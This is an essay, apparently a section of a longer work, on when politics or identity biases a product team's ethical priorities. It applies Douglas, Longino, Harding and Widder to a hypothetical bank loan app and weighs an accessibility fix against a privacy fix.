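Politics or identity biases a team's priorities only if it pulls them consistently away from some standard. People can reasonably judge ethical priorities by at least three standards: the facts about harm, the preferences of the people affected, and a defensible moral ranking. Philosophers of science have long argued over whether scientists' values distort their work. Few object when values influence which problems scientists study, but most object when values are used in place of evidence. If the same holds for product teams, politics is most clearly a bias when it changes what people believe about a harm or whose evidence they accept.

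### Three standards for one decision

Suppose the loan team from the first section has fixed its model and must now choose whether to fix an accessibility problem or a privacy problem first. In the two weeks before the next update, a screen-reader fault will stop 50 blind customers from applying for a loan. The app will also upload the contact lists of 4,000 customers, which together name 800,000 different people. The security engineer thinks there is one chance in a thousand that someone will steal the lists in that time, so the expected number of people with stolen details is 800. The blind tester persuades the team to fix the screen-reader fault first.

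His figures match the bank's records, so he has made no mistake about the facts. If he had told the team that 500 blind customers would fail, he would have exaggerated the harm tenfold. But the facts alone don't determine the ranking, because the bank's records don't show how bad being unable to apply for a loan is compared with having one's phone number stolen. Counting only thefts, fixing the screen-reader fault prevents more harm if the first is more than 16 times as bad as the second (derived).

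The bank then surveys its customers, and 70% say they would have stopped the upload first. By that standard, the tester has led the team away from what the public wants. But a survey of blind customers might have given the opposite result. The survey also left out most of the 800,000 people on the contact lists, because they are not customers.

A moral ranking could support either choice. Someone who prioritizes people completely shut out of a service would agree with the tester, while someone who thinks companies must not take personal details without consent would object that the upload wrongs 800,000 people even if no thief ever sees the lists.

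| Standard | What would count as a bias | Fixing the screen reader first |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about harm | Consistently over- or underestimating harm to some groups | No sign of bias, because the figures were right |
| Preferences of the affected public | Consistently departing from what those people would choose | Possible bias, because 70% of customers preferred to stop the upload |
| A defensible moral ranking | Consistently departing from that ranking | No sign of bias if exclusion comes first, but possible bias if consent does |

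The table uses the word "possible" because one decision cannot establish a consistent pattern. The facts are the easiest standard to apply, since people who vote for opposing parties can check the same records. Public preferences matter because the public bears the harm, but a majority can overlook 50 people. Jakesch and colleagues, who measured such preferences, warn that opinion research can inform ethical decisions but cannot replace sound ethical reasoning.

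### What the value-free ideal allows

The value-free ideal is the view that social, ethical and political values should not affect what scientists conclude from their evidence. In *Values in Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas traces its modern form to a debate in the 1950s. In her account, Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists could simply report probabilities. Isaac Levi argued that they should judge evidence by shared rules of inference and ignore the social consequences, and the value-free ideal grew out of his answer.

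There are good reasons to want judgments to be free of political and personal influence. The philosopher Longino notes in *How Values Can Be Good for Science* that people want scientists to accept theories impartially, not out of wishful thinking, and want results to hold for everyone, whatever their culture. Similarly, a conservative tester and a liberal one on a product team should be able to rely on the same bug report.

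But even defenders of the value-free ideal let values influence which projects scientists take on and which methods are ethically acceptable. Choosing which fault to fix is more like choosing a project than like interpreting data. So a security engineer who puts the contact lists first because she distrusts large institutions respects the ideal, as long as her politics doesn't affect her estimate of how likely a theft is. Practitioners who think politics should not influence ethical priorities at all are asking for more than the ideal requires.

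The comparison is limited because a scientist who chooses a dull project mostly wastes her own time and some funding, while a team that chooses the wrong fault to fix leaves other people to suffer the harm. The value-free ideal allows the team's values to influence its choice, but the choice can still be a bad one.

### How much evidence is enough

Values may also have a proper place in technical judgement. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, revived Rudner's argument using the term "inductive risk", the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In one of her cases, researchers dosed rats with dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Over the next 12 years, toxicologists evaluated the same liver slides three times, with different results, because they disagreed about which changes were cancerous. Finding too many cancers could lead to needless regulation,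 and missing some could leave people exposed to dioxin. Douglas argues that scientists should weigh such consequences when they decide how sure they need to be.

The same reasoning applies to a fault that a team only suspects. Let p be the probability that the loan model treats recent immigrants worse than other applicants. Let M be the cost of releasing an unfair model, and F the cost of delaying a fair one. Delay has the lower expected cost when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which gives:

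p > F/(F + M)

Based on the available records, the probability p that the model is unfair is 35%. One data scientist thinks releasing an unfair model is four times as bad as a needless delay, so her threshold for delaying is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and she wants to delay. Another thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, so his threshold is 50% and he wants to release. Their politics may explain why they weigh the mistakes differently, but they agree about the evidence. A lower threshold is not in itself an error, as with the reviewers who flagged features more or less readily.

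Douglas calls this an indirect role for values, in which they help determine whether the evidence is sufficient. In a direct role, a value is itself the reason for a choice, as when a scientist rejects a method because it would make primates suffer. Douglas accepts direct roles in choosing projects and methods, but not in interpreting evidence, because a scientist could then conclude that a drug is safe just from wanting it to be.

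Outsiders cannot see which role a value plays in someone's reasoning, and the person may not know either. Douglas proposes watching how people respond to new evidence. If more records reduce p to 5%, the data scientist who wanted to delay should agree to release. If she refuses, either she thinks an unfair release is more than 19 times as bad as a needless delay (derived), or she is using her values in place of evidence. Douglas thinks others would have grounds to stop relying on her judgement in either case.

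*Inductive Risk*, a defence of the value-free ideal, disputes this argument. It warns that using values to manage the risk of error would probably weaken the justification of scientific conclusions. A bank manager would face a version of this problem if one data scientist called a model unfair when there was a 20% chance that it was, and another did so only at 50%. She would learn little about the evidence from hearing that a model was "unfair".

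The data scientists could apply Jeffrey's solution by reporting 35% and letting the manager choose the threshold. Their values would still have some influence on the estimate, because they have already decided which ambiguous records to keep, and the manager will never see most of those decisions. But if the estimate is kept separate from the recommendation, people who disagree about how much a delay matters can at least see that they agree about the model.

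In *Douglas on Values*, Elliott (2013) raises a different objection, that the distinction between direct and indirect roles for values is ambiguous. It could concern how a value works in someone's reasoning or whether the consequences are intended. Douglas replies that she mainly means the role in reasoning. A team can use the distinction in that sense by asking whether a colleague's values affect how sure she needs to be or what she reports finding.

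### Criticism from people with different assumptions

Longino is more interested in how people criticise one another than in keeping each person's values in the right place. She argues that data support a conclusion only if one makes further assumptions. For example, a correlation between a hormone and a behaviour suggests that the hormone causes the behaviour only if one already assumes that hormones regulate behaviour and not the reverse. Similarly, the loan team might notice that blind customers rarely complain and conclude that the app works for them, but this follows only if blind customers can reach the complaint form.

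People rarely state such assumptions, so it often takes someone who doesn't share them to point them out. Longino proposes four conditions for effective criticism. For the loan team, these would require a meeting where people can challenge the ranking, managers who change it when a challenge succeeds, public standards for judging severity, and a fair hearing for the junior tester as well as the chief engineer. Many of the engineers in the previous section who raised concerns had such a meeting, but their managers would not change anything in response.

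On this view, the remedy for one-sided values is "more and different values". For Longino, someone who objects to a theory's social consequences has a reason to develop an alternative that fits the evidence equally well, but may not reject findings just because they dislike them. So a data scientist who thinks his colleagues exaggerate unfairness should produce a better analysis of the model's errors.

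Criticism within a group can't expose an assumption that everyone in the group shares. Longino adds that such criticism may strengthen the assumption, because it appears to have survived scrutiny. A team can be mixed by race, gender and disability and still agree about politics. In the Bay Area survey described earlier, about 14% of developers called themselves conservative. About 40% of six-person teams drawn at random from such a workforce would have no conservatives (derived).

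A liberal team might never ask whether the bank's fraud filter treats regular payments to a church or a gun shop as suspicious, and an entirely conservative team might never compare the model's errors on recent immigrants with those on other applicants. Engineers of the same gender tended to make similar prediction errors, and people with the same politics may likewise overlook the same harms, although nobody appears to have tested this on product teams. Longino's remedy is to also seek criticism from outside the community, which for a software team could mean outside reviewers or customers with different politics.

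Critics question other parts of Longino's account. Kitcher (2002), in *The Third Way*, finds it fruitful on the whole but calls her preferred version of pluralism "unclear and unmotivated". Pluralism here is the view that several accounts of the same process can be correct even if nobody can combine them. A product team has to release one version of the app, so it can use her ideas about criticism without settling that dispute. Longino herself says that estimates of how long nuclear waste containers will last cannot simply remain uncertain.

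Douglas thinks rules for communities are not enough, because they don't tell individuals what counts as a good argument. Elliott (2011) explains in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science* that she wanted standards a single scientist could apply without depending entirely on a social account like Longino's. A tester who writes the first draft of a ranking alone needs such standards before anyone can criticise it. But he also needs the criticism, since he may honestly follow every rule and still rely on an assumption he hasn't noticed.

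### What marginalised positions can reveal

Longino's account gives a reason to include people with different assumptions, but standpoint theorists go further. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, they think the positions of women and other less privileged groups can become productive starting points for inquiry, including inquiry into the lives of the privileged.

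In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, Harding (1993) argues that the ordinary scientific practice of having different researchers repeat an experiment tends to reveal the effects of one person's values, but not of values all the researchers share. Harding calls for "strong objectivity", in which researchers examine those shared values too, by beginning with questions that arise from marginalised people's lives.

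She takes an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women have done most of the work of caring for bodies and homes, which freed men in ruling groups for abstract work. The better women did it, the less those men saw it as work. Starting from women's lives raises the question of why society divides labour this way, which the men had little reason to ask.

If the loan team started from a blind customer's attempt to borrow money, it would ask questions that a list of defects does not raise, such as why the complaint form is behind a button that the screen reader skips, and why the team tests with screen readers only in the last week. The answers probably lie in the sighted managers' budget and schedule. This fits Harding's claim that marginalised lives provide the problems and the research agenda, "not the solutions".

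According to Wylie and Sismondo, in *Standpoint Theory*, critics mainly object that the theory must treat all members of an oppressed group as essentially alike and that it overstates what they know.

In response to the first complaint, Harding says that there is no typical woman's life and that women's lives are in some respects opposed to one another. The same is true of disabled customers. A blind customer might want the app to read every item on the screen aloud, while a customer with limited attention might want fewer items. A team that asks one blind employee to speak for all disabled people has misunderstood the theory.

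On the second complaint, Wylie's *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003) says only that oppressed people "may" know some things better because of what they typically experience. Wylie's later *Feminist Philosophy of Science* rejects the idea that they automatically know better about everything. Any advantage depends on the circumstances and the particular problem. The blind tester's experience should therefore count for a lot on the question of whether the app works with a screen reader, less on how a thief might steal the contact lists, and perhaps not at all on which fault is morally worse.

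Experience can also mislead. After years of using screen readers, the tester may work around a fault without thinking and so underestimate how badly it affects someone who lost her sight last month. Harding allows for this by describing marginalised lives as a necessary but not sufficient starting point for objectivity. Hard experience also doesn't reliably produce one political priority. Jakesch and colleagues found that respondents who had faced discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness before performance. Wylie's modest version of the theory has the advantage that researchers can test it, by checking whether people with relevant experience find more real faults without raising more false alarms.

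The theory gives less support to political minorities at work, because Harding is concerned with hierarchies that structure a whole society, such as race, class and gender. The only conservative on a liberal team doesn't acquire a marginalised standpoint just by being outnumbered. But he may well notice assumptions his colleagues share, so Longino's account gives the team a reason to listen to him.

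Rejecting neutrality can also become an excuse for partisanship. Olson and colleagues describe the neutrality of technology as a myth, and a developer who agrees might conclude that she needn't defend her ranking of ethical issues because every ranking is political. Neither Harding nor Douglas draws that conclusion. Harding rejects the view that all beliefs are equally valid, and says feminist claims about women conflict with sexist ones much as the claim that the earth is round conflicts with the claim that it is flat. Douglas writes that accepting values in science "does not eliminate the requirement for good arguments". If a colleague objects that the developer has exaggerated a harm, he may be right even if he isn't neutral either.

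### How companies treat complaints from experience

Some companies seem to trust numbers more than employees' accounts of their own experience. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) draws on interviews with 75 people, including developers, researchers and activists, between early 2021 and late 2023. Of these, 57 identified as men, 13 as women and four as non-binary. Some of the data came from work with colleagues who co-wrote the 2023 study of engineers' objections, so the two studies are not fully independent.

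Many interviewees considered ethics work a chore, particularly filling in model cards, documents that describe an AI model and its limits. One machine learning engineer, the only woman on her team, completed the release paperwork for one product and then had to do it for all of them. An engineer elsewhere disliked model cards because they were "subjective", meaning another person might answer the same questions differently. His team was building software to calculate the answers instead, and he wasn't sure whether the process needed a person.

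The most detailed case involves a woman of colour who worked on virtual reality software that showed users a pair of white hands. She asked for a choice of skin colours and a way to use the product with one hand. She first cited research that diversity brings users back, and when that failed, she described seeing white hands in place of her own. Someone told her "nobody asked for it". The team eventually made the hands grey, which she disliked because it avoided the subject of skin colour. She also held back because she feared colleagues would dismiss her concerns as quirks of her identity.

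Widder interprets this as a company discounting a complaint that came from experience. But her colleagues also rejected the published research, so they may have cared mainly about what paying customers wanted and ignored evidence of every kind. Her fear of dismissal supports his view more strongly, because it suggests employees may keep such concerns to themselves. Widder chose interviewees for variety and on other interviewees' recommendations, so the study can't show how common these experiences are.

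He wants companies to keep using numbers. He thinks measurements of how often facial recognition systems fail for different skin types and genders made people take AI ethics seriously. He proposes "humble technical practices", in which people doing technical work state what it cannot measure and direct others to other sources of knowledge. A report on the loan app could give the number of failed applications, note that this number leaves out customers who gave up before starting, and include what two or three of those customers said.

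Widder also makes the stronger claim that sharing lived experience is the "preeminent and most true form" of AI ethics. This goes further than Harding, who treats marginalised lives as a source of questions rather than a way to settle the answers. Widder's claim is also hard to apply when experiences conflict. If the blind tester describes failing to get a loan, and a colleague describes an abusive former partner finding her through someone else's contact list, both accounts deserve attention, but neither shows which fault the team should fix first.

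### A test for a single case

Teams have to plan their work before philosophers settle this question. To test a single disputed priority, they can ask whether they would still prioritize the concern if someone with opposite politics raised it with the same evidence.

Suppose the libertarian security engineer shows her team a log of the contact uploads, and a colleague dismisses the problem as one of her political obsessions. The colleague should imagine a socialist presenting the same log as an example of corporate surveillance. If he would fix the problem in that case, he is responding to the engineer's politics and not to the log. The engineer can test herself too, by asking whether she would still give the uploads top priority if a campaign group she despised had complained about them.

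People are poor judges of how fair they would be, so a team should test its fairness where it can. A manager could collect written concerns, remove the names and anything that reveals the writer's politics, and ask two people with different views to rank the concerns before any discussion.

Some unequal treatment of colleagues is reasonable. Suppose 20% of an app's features have real privacy problems. One reviewer flags 90% of the features with problems but also 60% of the sound ones, so her flag raises the chance that a feature has a problem to only about 27%. Another flags 50% of the features with problems and 5% of the sound ones, so his flag raises it to about 71%. Giving his flags more weight for this reason is not a political bias. But once both can support their flags with the same log, their past records should matter much less.

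The test works less well for identity. A white colleague of the woman in Widder's study couldn't have raised her concern with the same evidence, because part of that evidence was her experience of seeing hands that were not her colour. A conservative woman of colour could have, so the team could still test for political bias. The team could also have given everyone hands of the wrong colour for a day. That would have turned some of her experience into evidence that others could check, though they would have lacked the lifetime of similar experiences that made it matter to her.

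A company that neglects concerns consistently would also pass the test. If it would have told anyone that "nobody asked for it", it treated her the same as everyone else but still ignored a real problem. The test also can't be applied to concerns that nobody raises, which are the particular danger on a politically one-sided team.

Finally, some concerns depend on values that the other side rejects. A socialist and a libertarian can agree on how a model approves loans but disagree about whether unequal approval rates are unfair. If the concern disappears when the libertarian presents the evidence, this may only show that he has a different idea of fairness. Swapping the speakers will not help then, and the team has to argue about the moral ranking.

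### Should teams justify unpopular priorities?

Jakesch and colleagues suggest that guidelines could ask practitioners to justify any choice that goes against widely held preferences. They see surveys of the public as a way to bring hidden value judgements into open debate and put them on record.

The loan team might have a good reason to put fairness before privacy, even though most respondents in the survey did the opposite. Testing the model for fairness means recording who is a recent immigrant. The team could explain that it will collect this one fact, use it only for testing and then delete it. A colleague who cares about privacy could then object to specific parts of the plan, which is more useful than suspecting the team's politics.

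Such a rule makes sense because practitioners differ politically from the public. Practitioners in the survey were twice as likely to lean liberal, so their departures from public preferences may tend in one direction without anyone noticing. But the rule would do little where politics seems to matter most. Liberals and conservatives differed most reliably over the choice between fairness and performance, and the public split almost evenly on it. A team could therefore follow its own politics on that choice without having to explain anything, because there is no common preference to depart from.

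The rule could also put an unfair burden on minorities. Few customers are blind, so a majority might regularly prefer to fix other faults. The team would then have to justify every accessibility improvement it made, but never a decision to leave one out. Jakesch and colleagues themselves warn that consensus alone may not justify a requirement in a specific setting. A fairer rule would also require teams to justify following the majority when doing so leaves some people unable to use the product.

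People can write a justification that hides their real reason. An earlier section described a researcher who opposed surveillance but persuaded his managers with an argument about staffing. A team could make this harder by stating in advance what evidence would change its ranking, an idea borrowed from Douglas's check. For example, the loan team could write that it will stop the upload first if the risk of theft exceeds one in a hundred. If it then does nothing when the risk reaches one in fifty, its colleagues can reasonably doubt the reason it gave.

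Whoever sets the priority should have to explain it. If the product manager overrules the team because a regulator may fine the bank, she should write the justification. If the developers wrote it, it would record their values, which had no effect on the decision.
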